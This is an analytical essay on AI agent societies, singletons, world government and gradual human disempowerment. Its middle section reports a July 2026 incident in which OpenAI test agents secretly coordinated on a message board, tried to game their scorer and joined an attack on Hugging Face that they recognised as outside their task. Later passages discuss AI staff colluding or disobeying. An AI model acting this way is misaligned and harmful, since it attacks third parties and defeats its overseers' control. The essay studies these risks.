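| Small simulated communities | Autonomy | Competing objectives, scale |
| A simulation with 10,000 agents | Scale and complexity | Competing objectives, rules that are not fixed by the designer |
| Simulated markets, often with two agents | Competing objectives, some autonomy | Scale, open-ended choices |
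| Trading programs on real exchanges | Objectives, rules, scale | Autonomy, because they follow strategies set in advance |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Scale and complexity | Evidence of autonomy and stable objectives |

Moltbook looks most like a society, since large numbers of agents post, comment and vote there. But outsiders can't tell from the posts how much of this the agents chose to do and how much their users told them to do. For example, a user may have told an agent to write a post calling for agents to organise.

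The standard's requirement of a large population can be challenged because it would exclude a few agents who govern themselves by elaborate rules, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. The standard does help separate the question of whether a group is a society from whether it is a single agent. A group whose members have no aims of their own may fail as a society but be easier to describe as one agent for the same reason.

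### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together.

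Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their goal was still to get the automatic scorer to pass them, so a method that worked for one agent might work for all. Some agents with identical tasks formed their own teams, while larger projects included dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks.

The agent that started the board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived and chose a different name so that the others could tell them apart. The second agent became a major organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, reasoning that "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent two days later, as other coordinators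 became more active.

Agents often delegated parts of their assignments to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this organiser. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage what they shared, but these did not always work, and agents sometimes duplicated each other's work or came into conflict.

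Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the others useful information. Recruiter agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments.

On 11 July, after one agent reported a promising lead at Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds left their other projects to pursue it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of all the attack's central coordinators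 that METR had identified. METR does not know why the runs ended. Activity at Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

METR's figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they relied on AI systems that often made mistakes. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

### One agent, many or a crowd?

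The number of agents depends on the frame here too. There were about 1,200 instances on the board but only a few underlying models, mainly one internal OpenAI model. The shared models explain why so many instances reasoned alike when they found the board, but not how they divided the work, since instances of the same model took on different roles.

One could instead describe the board as a crowd. The agents had similar problems and similar ways of thinking, so they might have moved together without the group having a goal, as shoppers do when they all run from a fire alarm. This explains much of the rush towards Hugging Face. It may even explain some of the apparent sacrifices, because many volunteers believed they could no longer get a passing score and so had little to lose.

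But an observer who described the board as a crowd wouldn't have predicted the chain of delegation, or that recruiters would seek out the agents with least to lose. A single planner with 1,200 workers would have done the same, giving the riskiest experiments to the workers it could best spare. The board's members also shared a false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They devoted large projects to this problem, although METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who assumed that the board had this false belief and the goal of passing would have predicted much of its work.

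Yet the board was not much like a single mind, because it had no settled way to turn its members' views into a decision, coordinators came and went, and agents that disagreed could carry on with other projects. By Lee and colleagues' criteria, it had scale and considerable autonomy, but its rules were informal and its members' objectives overlapped heavily. The evidence is consistent with many agents forming a loose group agent for a few days, while others around them mostly followed the crowd.

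Researchers also disagree about how much the agents gained by combining. METR thinks the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents used discoveries others had shared. But during the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method they wanted, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

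A version of the causal test could distinguish better between these descriptions. Researchers would rerun the agents' test in a secure copy of the original environment and convince the agents that the scorer did not check how they got their answers. If the board had the goal of passing, its members should stop their research and submit their answers without attacking Hugging Face. If most of them joined the attack because their peers had, many should still join once a few had begun. METR could not have run this experiment during its investigation because it was unable to query the main model involved.

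## Will one agent come to act for the whole world?

The message board of July 2026 lasted a few days and never had a settled way of making decisions. The opposite extreme would be an agent that acts for the whole world and that nobody can remove. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an arrangement a *singleton* and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

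A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, because they could challenge it. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### How varied a singleton could be

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The citizens of a world republic could have very different goals, as those of a liberal state do, and could elect the people who decide for everyone. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. For example, a singleton could end an arms race that no country dares to leave, or prevent a scramble for resources in space.

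A less obvious form is a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to favour one another. Suppose that a country gives up 3 units a year by following the code. If the others accept it as a follower, it gains 10 units when they all follow the code, and proportionally less when fewer do. It then does better by following the code than by openly refusing once more than 30 percent of the others follow it. But a country could also pretend to follow the code, and so gain the favours without giving up the 3 units. If inspectors catch half of the pretenders, and those caught gain nothing, honesty is better than pretence only once more than 60 percent of the others follow the code. If inspectors catch fewer than 30 percent, pretence is always better. Bostrom accordingly says that the code's spread depends on whether people can monitor and enforce it. The code must also prescribe enough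 for world society to pursue goals in a coordinated way.

He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. This seems too generous, because countries with identical values could still fail to act as one agent, just as two players with identical payoffs could get stuck at the worse outcome in the coordination game that Jørgensen and colleagues analysed.

### Bostrom's argument

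Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His first argument is that people have organised at ever higher levels, from bands and chiefdoms to city-states and nation states, and now also in regional alliances and international institutions, a trend that would lead to a singleton if it continued. However, extrapolated dates for a world state differ by 1,500 years, and the number of states has risen since 1945. The newest levels are also weaker than the older ones. An emperor could often punish a province that tried to leave, while a member of the European Union can leave by giving notice. Adding a level at the top doesn't bring a singleton closer unless that level gains power over the ones below.

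New technology might provide this power. Bostrom mentions better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communication technology and AI. In Williamson's model of hierarchies, a modest improvement in how well each level passed on orders removed the limit on a firm's size, and the same improvement would help a world government. Bostrom acknowledges that cryptography could instead make strong central control harder.

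A singleton could also begin with one project, if a state or company gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. Or countries might agree to create a singleton because they needed one to solve their common problems. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the process. But people might resist, since a singleton that went bad would ruin a whole civilisation rather than one country.

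His last premise is that a singleton might be permanently stable once it forms. The long-run odds of having a world government depend heavily on this premise. Suppose that in any century without a world government, there is a 2 percent chance that one forms. If it can never break up, there is about a 64 percent chance that one will exist after 5,000 years, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty. But if a world government has a 10 percent chance of breaking up in each century, then in the long run the world will have one only about a sixth of the time. A government that breaks up was arguably never a singleton, because it could not prevent every threat to itself.

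Division could also become permanent if people spread so far into space that no agency could ever control them all. If this also had a 2 percent chance of happening in each century, it would be as likely as a singleton to come first.

### Succession and disloyal staff

Powerful regimes have often failed from within. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after he died without an adult heir. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the parliament building, but its officers refused.

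AI could remove both causes of failure. A human ruler's successor may have different goals, but operators can copy an AI system exactly and could run the same version for centuries on new hardware. A government with AI soldiers and police would also depend less on people who might disobey orders or take bribes.

However, a government that never updated its AI would adapt badly to a changing world. If it allowed updates, whoever controlled them could change the system's goals, so rivals would have reason to fight for that control, as they once fought for the throne.

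AI staff may not be loyal either. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack, and METR found that they had recognised it as unethical and outside their task. If a regime's soldiers were all copies of one model, a flaw that made one disobey could make them all disobey at once. The regime could use different models to check one another, but it would then have to stop them from colluding. AI would therefore probably make a regime less likely to fall because of a death or a mutiny, but would add a new risk of losing its whole staff in a day.

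### Close competitors and prepared defenders

A project that leads in AI gains lasting control only if its lead is large enough. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes enormous abilities from what Bostrom calls "superpowers". An AI has a superpower in an area such as hacking or strategy only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could be far better at hacking than anything that exists today and still lack that superpower, because its rivals might be nearly as good.

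Suppose that a leader is six months ahead of ten equally capable rivals, and that the rivals' capabilities simply add up.

| Time for capability to double | Leader compared with one rival | Leader compared with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 0.14 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 0.28 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 6.4 times |

If capability doubles every four months, the leader would have to be more than 13 months ahead to match all ten rivals together. If it doubles every month, a six-month lead is more than enough. This route to a singleton depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, and Drexler agrees that such a speed-up could open a large gap between the two leading contenders. The leader would need a smaller lead if its rivals refused to work together, and a larger one if they could steal or imitate its technology.

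Drexler also thinks that a world with good defences could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share its values. AI systems would first design attacks and defences against each other in simulations that favoured the attackers. Defenders would then deploy the best defences, with ample resources, before any dangerous agent existed. They would monitor everyone they did not trust for threatening physical capabilities, and keep enough force ready to block them. Drexler adds that anyone trying to take over the world, openly or secretly, would risk a pre-emptive response from other powers.

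The difficulty is deciding who runs the defences. If each power runs its own, its rivals may see them as preparations for an attack, which is how arms races start today. If one impartial service protects everyone, it must be able to watch and stop any state, which would make it much like a singleton. Drexler leaves these political questions open. His plan gives good reason to doubt that a rogue AI must end up ruling the world, but weaker reason to expect power to stay divided.

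### Many AI services and no single agent

Drexler also questions whether advanced AI will be an agent with goals for the world. He describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything, although no system in it pursues a goal beyond its own task.

For example, a city that needs a bridge might ask one service to design it, a second to find weaknesses in the design, and a third to predict whether residents would approve. The council would then decide. Each service may be perfectly rational, but this doesn't make the collection one rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the services' utilities, and rational agents can interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than necessary. Drexler also points out that the council can choose between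 competing services. Modeling the services as a single agent leaves out that choice.

Drexler accepts that developers could combine services into an agent, and that evolutionary pressures could produce one by accident. But he thinks developers can prevent services from colluding. A translation service that works as a fixed function, for instance, can't negotiate with other services or change its behaviour to suit them. The agents on the July message board could do both. His picture is therefore most plausible where developers choose fixed, limited services even though they could build more adaptable agents.

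A collection of services could also make its owner extremely powerful. A state that controlled enough of these services could become a singleton, even if none of its AI systems had goals for the world.

### What distance prevents

Distance now hardly limits control on Earth, since light could circle the equator in about 0.13 seconds, but it would limit control between stars. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, so a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years. If a colony there rebelled, Earth would find out 4.2 years later. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive, giving the rebels more than 46 years to prepare. When letters from Calcutta took six months to reach London, the East India Company's directors could not stop their officers from starting wars.

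But a government that can't give timely orders can still give them in advance. It could send colonists with a fixed constitution, or with copies of an AI system that already has its goals and enough local force to pursue them. The causal test for group agency shows the limit of this approach. If something changes only on Earth, the colony can't respond to it for at least 4.2 years. Earth and the colony could therefore act as one agent in a plan lasting centuries, but as two in any matter they must settle within months. The copies might also diverge as each learned from its own surroundings, and any correction from Earth would be years out of date.

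Signal delay therefore makes a singleton spanning several stars harder to maintain, but not impossible. The delay also doesn't create separate singletons at neighbouring stars, because Bostrom requires separate singletons to be out of causal contact, and ships and signals can still travel between those stars.

Communication delay also does not keep the world divided among many agents before anyone leaves the solar system. A singleton that formed on Earth first could choose who left and with what goals. It could also forbid anyone to leave. The economist Robin Hanson describes this as one of his worries about world government in *Beware Competent World Govt*.

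### Can an agent hold together without rivals?

Bodies, insect colonies and states all became cohesive while competing with others of their kind. A world-scale agent would have no competitors, so some other process would have to hold it together.

With only one group, the Price equation's term for selection between groups is zero, so only selection within the group remains. If everyone in the earlier example belonged to one world-sized group, the cooperators' share would fall from 55 percent to about 7 percent in eight generations.

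Competition also corrects mistakes in ways that don't depend on reproduction. Bostrom notes that if a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. Hanson suggests in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak government may be a large part of why societies have competed so much, and so adapted. Better government could let a badly directed society survive longer and become more dysfunctional. He expects this to work out in the long run, because better government would also help well-directed societies do much better, and the differences between societies would favour adaptation. But that requires several separately governed societies, and under a single world government there would be only one.

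In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether global governance would decay from within. Large software systems decay because each change makes their parts more dependent on one another. Eventually they become so hard to change that engineers discard them and start again. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, although the emperor Justinian had the Roman code simplified. Industries with very few firms innovate less. Empires rise and fall, and a 2023 study that Hanson later added found that ancient states became more vulnerable as they aged. But whole biospheres and competitive industries seem to keep improving, and Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to.

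His examples are better evidence for stagnation than for collapse. He notes that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die in a given year than younger ones. Slow growth is dangerous for a firm when its competitors grow faster, but a singleton would have no competitors. The empires did have neighbours, so it is hard to know how much of their decline had internal causes.

*A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue published online, explains why stagnation might still end in collapse. Without rivals, an organisation can decline until it is barely competent enough to survive. It can then get through one crisis but not two at once. If two unrelated kinds of crisis each strike in one year in ten, they coincide about once a century, so a world government in this state would last about a hundred years on average.

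### Design, treaty and enforcement

Competition between groups stops members from exploiting their group, at least where groups that fail to stop them lose out, and it removes groups with bad institutions. A singleton would need other ways to do both.

Enforcement can make cooperation the more successful behaviour. Suppose a member who doesn't cooperate leaves one more offspring than a member who does. If enforcers catch half of those who don't cooperate, cooperators will do better on average as long as the penalty reduces a caught member's offspring by more than two. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which behaviour succeeds, and enforcement is one way to do so. The enforcers also need a reason to do their job, because an inspector who takes bribes may do better than an honest one. AI could make inspection much cheaper, but someone would then have to inspect the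 AI.

Designers could remove the temptation altogether by having a central authority make every AI worker from one carefully checked file, so that no worker could spread by exploiting the others. A body similarly grows from a single cell, but bodies with a harmful mutation in that cell tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection removes the error. An error in the master file would reach every worker in the world, and there would be no other world to outcompete the faulty one. Designers could test different versions in simulations, but only against problems they had thought of.

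A treaty has roughly the opposite strengths. It leaves the states separate, so they can still try different institutions, copy what works and avoid what fails. But a member can cheat or leave, and a treaty that others cannot enforce may fail when a member has most to gain by breaking it.

A singleton could combine these methods. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep many different societies inside it to reduce the danger of stagnation. Competition among these societies could show which school system or tax law works best, but it would not test the singleton's highest-level rules, because every society would live under the same ones. A singleton can use design and enforcement instead of competition to keep its members in line, but it has no comparable substitute for competition to test the singleton as a whole.

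### A world agent with few powers

Many of these worries apply less to a world-level agent that does very little. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security or does a few other minimal tasks, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, the speaker who warns about decay pictures a coordinating body above smaller units. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global governance very simple and modular, with few parts depending on one another. The smaller units could then keep competing in everything except, say, war and the most dangerous technologies.

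This arrangement would be nesting if the units really kept control of their own affairs. But a body able to stop any state from building a forbidden weapon could probably also make that state pay taxes or change its laws. It might have all the powers of a singleton without using them. The units would have to trust it not to use them, unless they could still remove it.

Suppose there are five states, each with a strength of 20, and allies' strengths add up. An enforcer with a strength of 50 can defeat any two states, which have 40 between them, but any three could remove it. So it can police individual states but can't rule against the wishes of a majority. Under Bostrom's definition it is not a singleton, because it can't prevent every threat to its own existence.

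Rapid progress in AI could easily upset this balance. If one state tripled its strength to 60, the enforcer could no longer stop it. If the enforcer tripled its strength to 150, all five states together could not remove it. The members would have to keep measuring one another's capabilities and adjust the enforcer's strength in time, which would be easier if AI developed slowly. An enforcer with a narrow goal might not want more power, but the members would have to be confident that its goal was narrow, and nobody can yet establish what goal a trained AI system is pursuing.

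### What the great powers have agreed so far

No body with such powers over AI exists. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

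Their official statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

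The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims more fully on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also says they will keep competing and their interests will not always coincide.

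Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the Chinese news agency's account, which Rediff also quotes, Xi called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A spoken summary by one side is weaker evidence of a commitment than a text that both have published.

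At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed a stronger form of coordination, global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These agreements provide for exchanging information and, if Bessent's account is right, limiting some uses of AI. They don't create an agency that can inspect laboratories or halt projects in either country. The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made a misunderstanding less likely, but the two governments stayed rivals for almost thirty more years. The talks fit Bostrom's view that demand for coordination grows as the dangers become more obvious, but they are only slight evidence that it will lead to a singleton.

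Laboratories also coordinate mostly by sharing information. Even METR, which OpenAI let read transcripts of the July attack, could not query the main model involved. If the two governments exchange methods for testing models, laboratories in both countries may start to run similar tests, but this would not give them a common procedure for deciding what to release.

By the working test for agency, the two countries are fairly clearly not one agent at present. Someone who treated them as one agent with the goal of safe AI would have predicted the incident channel, but not the restrictions the US imposed three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected.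 Someone who saw two rivals, each afraid of an accident and of falling behind, would have had reason to expect both the channel and the restrictions.

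## What happens to smaller agents inside larger ones

Smaller agents may lose control to the larger agents they belong to, even if no singleton ever forms. For example, the United States and China could remain separate agents while each gains control at the expense of its own citizens, and a firm could do the same to its staff. A member of a group may become less capable, or it may keep its abilities but have less effect on events because everything around it has grown stronger.

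### What cells lost

The best measurements of members becoming simpler come from cells. *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity* (McShea, 2002) compared cells of animals and land plants with protists, which are complex cells that live on their own. McShea counted the kinds of parts visible in published electron micrographs or mentioned in descriptions, as *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) explains. Biologists often leave out common parts such as mitochondria, so he assumed that every cell had a standard set of these unless a description indicated otherwise. The table gives the average number of part types beyond that set, including some doubtful ones.

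| Cells | Cell types sampled | Additional part types |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30 | 2.77 |
| Choanoflagellates, close relatives of animals | 5 | 4.60 |
| Land plants | 18 | 2.44 |
| Chlorophytes, algae related to land plants | 10 | 3.90 |
| Protists in general | 26 | 5.54 |

Animal cells had half as many additional part types as protists. The gap is smaller but still clear when each group is compared with its close relatives, which is the fairer test. However, animal cells have more free-floating parts than choanoflagellates, with an average of 0.36 compared with none.

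These comparisons are between living species, so they show the loss only indirectly. The 30 animal cell types also share an ancestor, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate origins of multicellular life would be. But bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies, fit the pattern one level up. In colonies whose members are more specialised, each member has fewer kinds of parts.

McShea thinks that as cells in a body lose parts, they also lose flexibility, which he calls "machinification". This may benefit the body, because cells that can pursue their own advantage are dangerous to it, as cancer shows. But a count of part types doesn't measure flexibility. White blood cells still hunt bacteria through the body's tissues, and an observer can predict this behaviour well by ascribing a goal to them. McShea also says there is no positive evidence yet for his preferred explanation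 of the loss of parts, that natural selection removes those a specialised cell no longer needs.

He offers two opposing possibilities for people, which he labels "unsupported speculation". Life in a complex society might make people simpler and less adaptable, or people might keep abilities that daily life no longer requires and use them for science and art. Cells lost their parts through inherited changes over many generations, whereas people can lose control within a few years without changing physically. The comparison shows only that growth at one level can come with losses at the level below.

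### When the whole no longer needs its parts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence while keeping all their abilities. They argue that firms and states serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these organisations can't run without people. AI could remove their need for people in several places.

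Larger agents such as firms depend on people most obviously for *labour*. Firms need people to make things and, because workers have wages to spend, to buy them. About 60 percent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of it. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff may lose to a competitor that replaces them. As wages shrink, firms also have less reason to make what people want, because people have less to spend.

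Taxes also give a state a reason to invest in its citizens. Suppose a school programme costs $10 billion a year and raises citizens' earnings by $40 billion. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets back $12 billion, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would fund the programme. If AI does most of the work and the programme raises earnings by only $5 billion, the state gets back $1.5 billion. A ruler would then fund the programme only if he or she cared about the citizens or had to answer to them.

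Governments also need people in order to use force. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, as an elite unit did in Moscow in August 1991, but autonomous weapons might not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep their forces under human control.

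Finally, governments rely on *consent*. Most people pay taxes and obey rules without anyone forcing them to, and officials use their own judgement in applying the law. A state that automated its offices and could stop protests before they began would need much less cooperation.

Culture may lose a similar safeguard. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas circulating even if no humans believed them.

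These changes can reinforce one another, since firms that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying for more of it. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen even if no AI seeks power and each system does exactly what its operator asked.

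Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI and temporary loss of control from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people never again have a realistic way to restore their influence.

The main historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI, overstates this evidence by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, citizens have little political power, but most are not poor. Norway is an important exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its example supports the proposal's main advice to pass such taxes while governments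 still need their citizens.

Being needed has never been enough to protect people. The East India Company needed Bengal's weavers but forced them to sell at its prices, and the weavers had no way to withhold their work. Samsung's workers could threaten to strike, but that threat would give them little leverage if AI ran the chip plants. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a related doubt about whether the theory assumes present institutions serve people better than they do.

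### Production with nobody in charge

Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a related scenario in 2023, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate their internal work to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies, which can close deals sooner. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers. For example, an automated mine could sell ore to a smelter, which could sell metal to a robot maker, which could sell diggers to the mine. Since the web has no commercial reason to protect people, it eventually harms them.

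The web need not have a goal. An observer might predict its growth from each company's incentives. People could therefore lose control without any larger agent gaining it, so their loss of control alone would not be evidence of an upward shift.

In 2024 Critch estimated an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI and go extinct as a result, for instance through pollution or resource depletion. He put most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The quoted passage gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as one researcher's judgement.

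A reader of a later post asked why companies would do things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Competition offers a partial answer. Suppose two automated firms start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows 20 percent a year, while the other pays half of them to its owners and grows 10 percent. After 20 years, the first will be almost six times as large as the second. Firms that give people little to spend could come to make up most of the economy. But the first firm's owners could still vote to take their profits, unless they had lost that right or could no longer enforce it.

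### Owners, voters and advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection in a general form. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may keep their pay low, and governments can tax those wages. On this argument, a few people could end up with most of the wealth, but there is little reason to expect everyone to lose control.

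People who own assets can still lose their share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If a family's savings grow 5 percent a year in an economy that grows 30 percent, the family will be 63 percent richer after ten years, but its share of total wealth will have fallen by almost 90 percent. A fund that held shares in every company would avoid this, provided that people could buy into the fastest-growing ones.

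*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that supporting humans will be cheap for a rich AI economy only if AI doesn't want anything humans have. If AI can outbid people for land, energy and materials, people will have less to fall back on when bargaining fails. In the paper's model, a legal right to trade protects people only while AI's dependence on them, plus what AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share they need. If these come to 10 and 5 percent and people need 12 percent, the right protects them. If AI's dependence then falls to 2 percent, the total drops to 7 percent and the right no longer protects them.

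The main disagreement is whether AI will act for its owners, as the ownership objection assumes, or bargain for itself, as the model assumes. If developers can reliably make AI serve its owners, the objection is a strong argument against the claim that everyone will be disempowered, but it gives little reason to think that people who own nothing would be protected.

Those people may still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents in a new kind of company with human owners, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is legally correct, but a vote changes little if ministers cannot understand the systems that carry out their decisions, or if the government loses nothing by ignoring the election result. Elections protect people best if voters use them to set limits on automated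 government while officials, soldiers and taxpayers can still refuse to cooperate.

Honest AI advisers might warn people before they lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because only a few states and companies lead in AI, their heads could coordinate after such a warning. It guesses that all humans losing power to AI that does what people want is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

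A post from Kulveit's research group, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that firms and states will have AI advisers too, and better ones. Today a person in a dispute with a large company faces other people and can sometimes outsmart them. If both sides use AI, the company can pay for more AI reasoning. Its systems can also share information and follow one strategy, while individuals' advisers serve people who want different things. Readers objected that the advisers of people with similar values could coordinate well too. The group tried to study such bargaining in experiments but had to scale the work back for lack of money.

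Advisers might also change what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people receiving recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI. In some simulations, the people's values changed drastically even though the AI's influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Because these were simulations in simple environments, the results show how this could happen but not how large the effect would be on real people.

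Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and that the mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke major conflict. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Whether resistance succeeds will depend on its timing, because strikes and refusals lose force as AI takes over the work. Rising incomes may also keep people from noticing their loss of influence until late.

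Together, the objections make it less likely that everyone will lose control, but there is still strong reason to worry that most people will. If a few owners and officials keep control of the largest firms and states, everyone else inside them will still have lost it.

### More output or more control?

AI also gives individuals abilities that only organisations used to have. A person working alone can now use AI for help with programming, translation or contracts, when they once would have had to hire someone. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI made up for a missing teammate, but the experiment measured only people's work on product ideas, and the company still decided which products to make.

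A smaller agent can produce more while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, although their cultures are marginal within the states around them.

In a hypothetical example from the post on AI representatives, people have 60 percent of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. If AI makes people twice as capable but corporations and states five times as capable, people can do more than before, but their share of the agency falls to 37.5 percent.

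How much people gain from AI depends on what they use it for. A tenant who uses AI to learn Portuguese or design a shed benefits fully, whatever AI her landlord has. If she uses it to contest a rent increase, his AI may cancel out her advantage. AI could therefore greatly expand what people can do on their own while weakening them in disputes with organisations.

The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. Surveys of AI adoption show who uses it, and workplace experiments mostly show what people produce with it. Researchers could measure control more directly by checking whether individuals win disputes with firms more often than before when both sides use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

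*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't steer still controls where the car goes, as long as she chooses the destination and can change it on the way.

### Arrangements that leave the parts some control

A *federation* gives provinces their own taxes, courts and police, so they can act without asking the centre. These powers are worth more than a veto, which lets a province block a national law but not build a school. Bennett's theorem is a weak reason for the centre to accept such limits, since it implies that a whole may adapt badly if its parts have very few options. But a strong province can oppress the people in it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas kept Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and the US government sent soldiers to escort them in.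 Provinces can also lose their independence in practice if they all run their services on AI that the centre supplies and can alter.

*Rights against the whole* protect individuals more directly, but someone outside the whole's control has to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* grants that laws would keep people safe if they still constrained AI after people had lost their leverage. The difficulty is ensuring that they still would. Rights can also protect people's welfare without preserving their agency. One reader of the post on AI representatives hoped that AI would treat people as people treat their pets, which often live well but decide very little.

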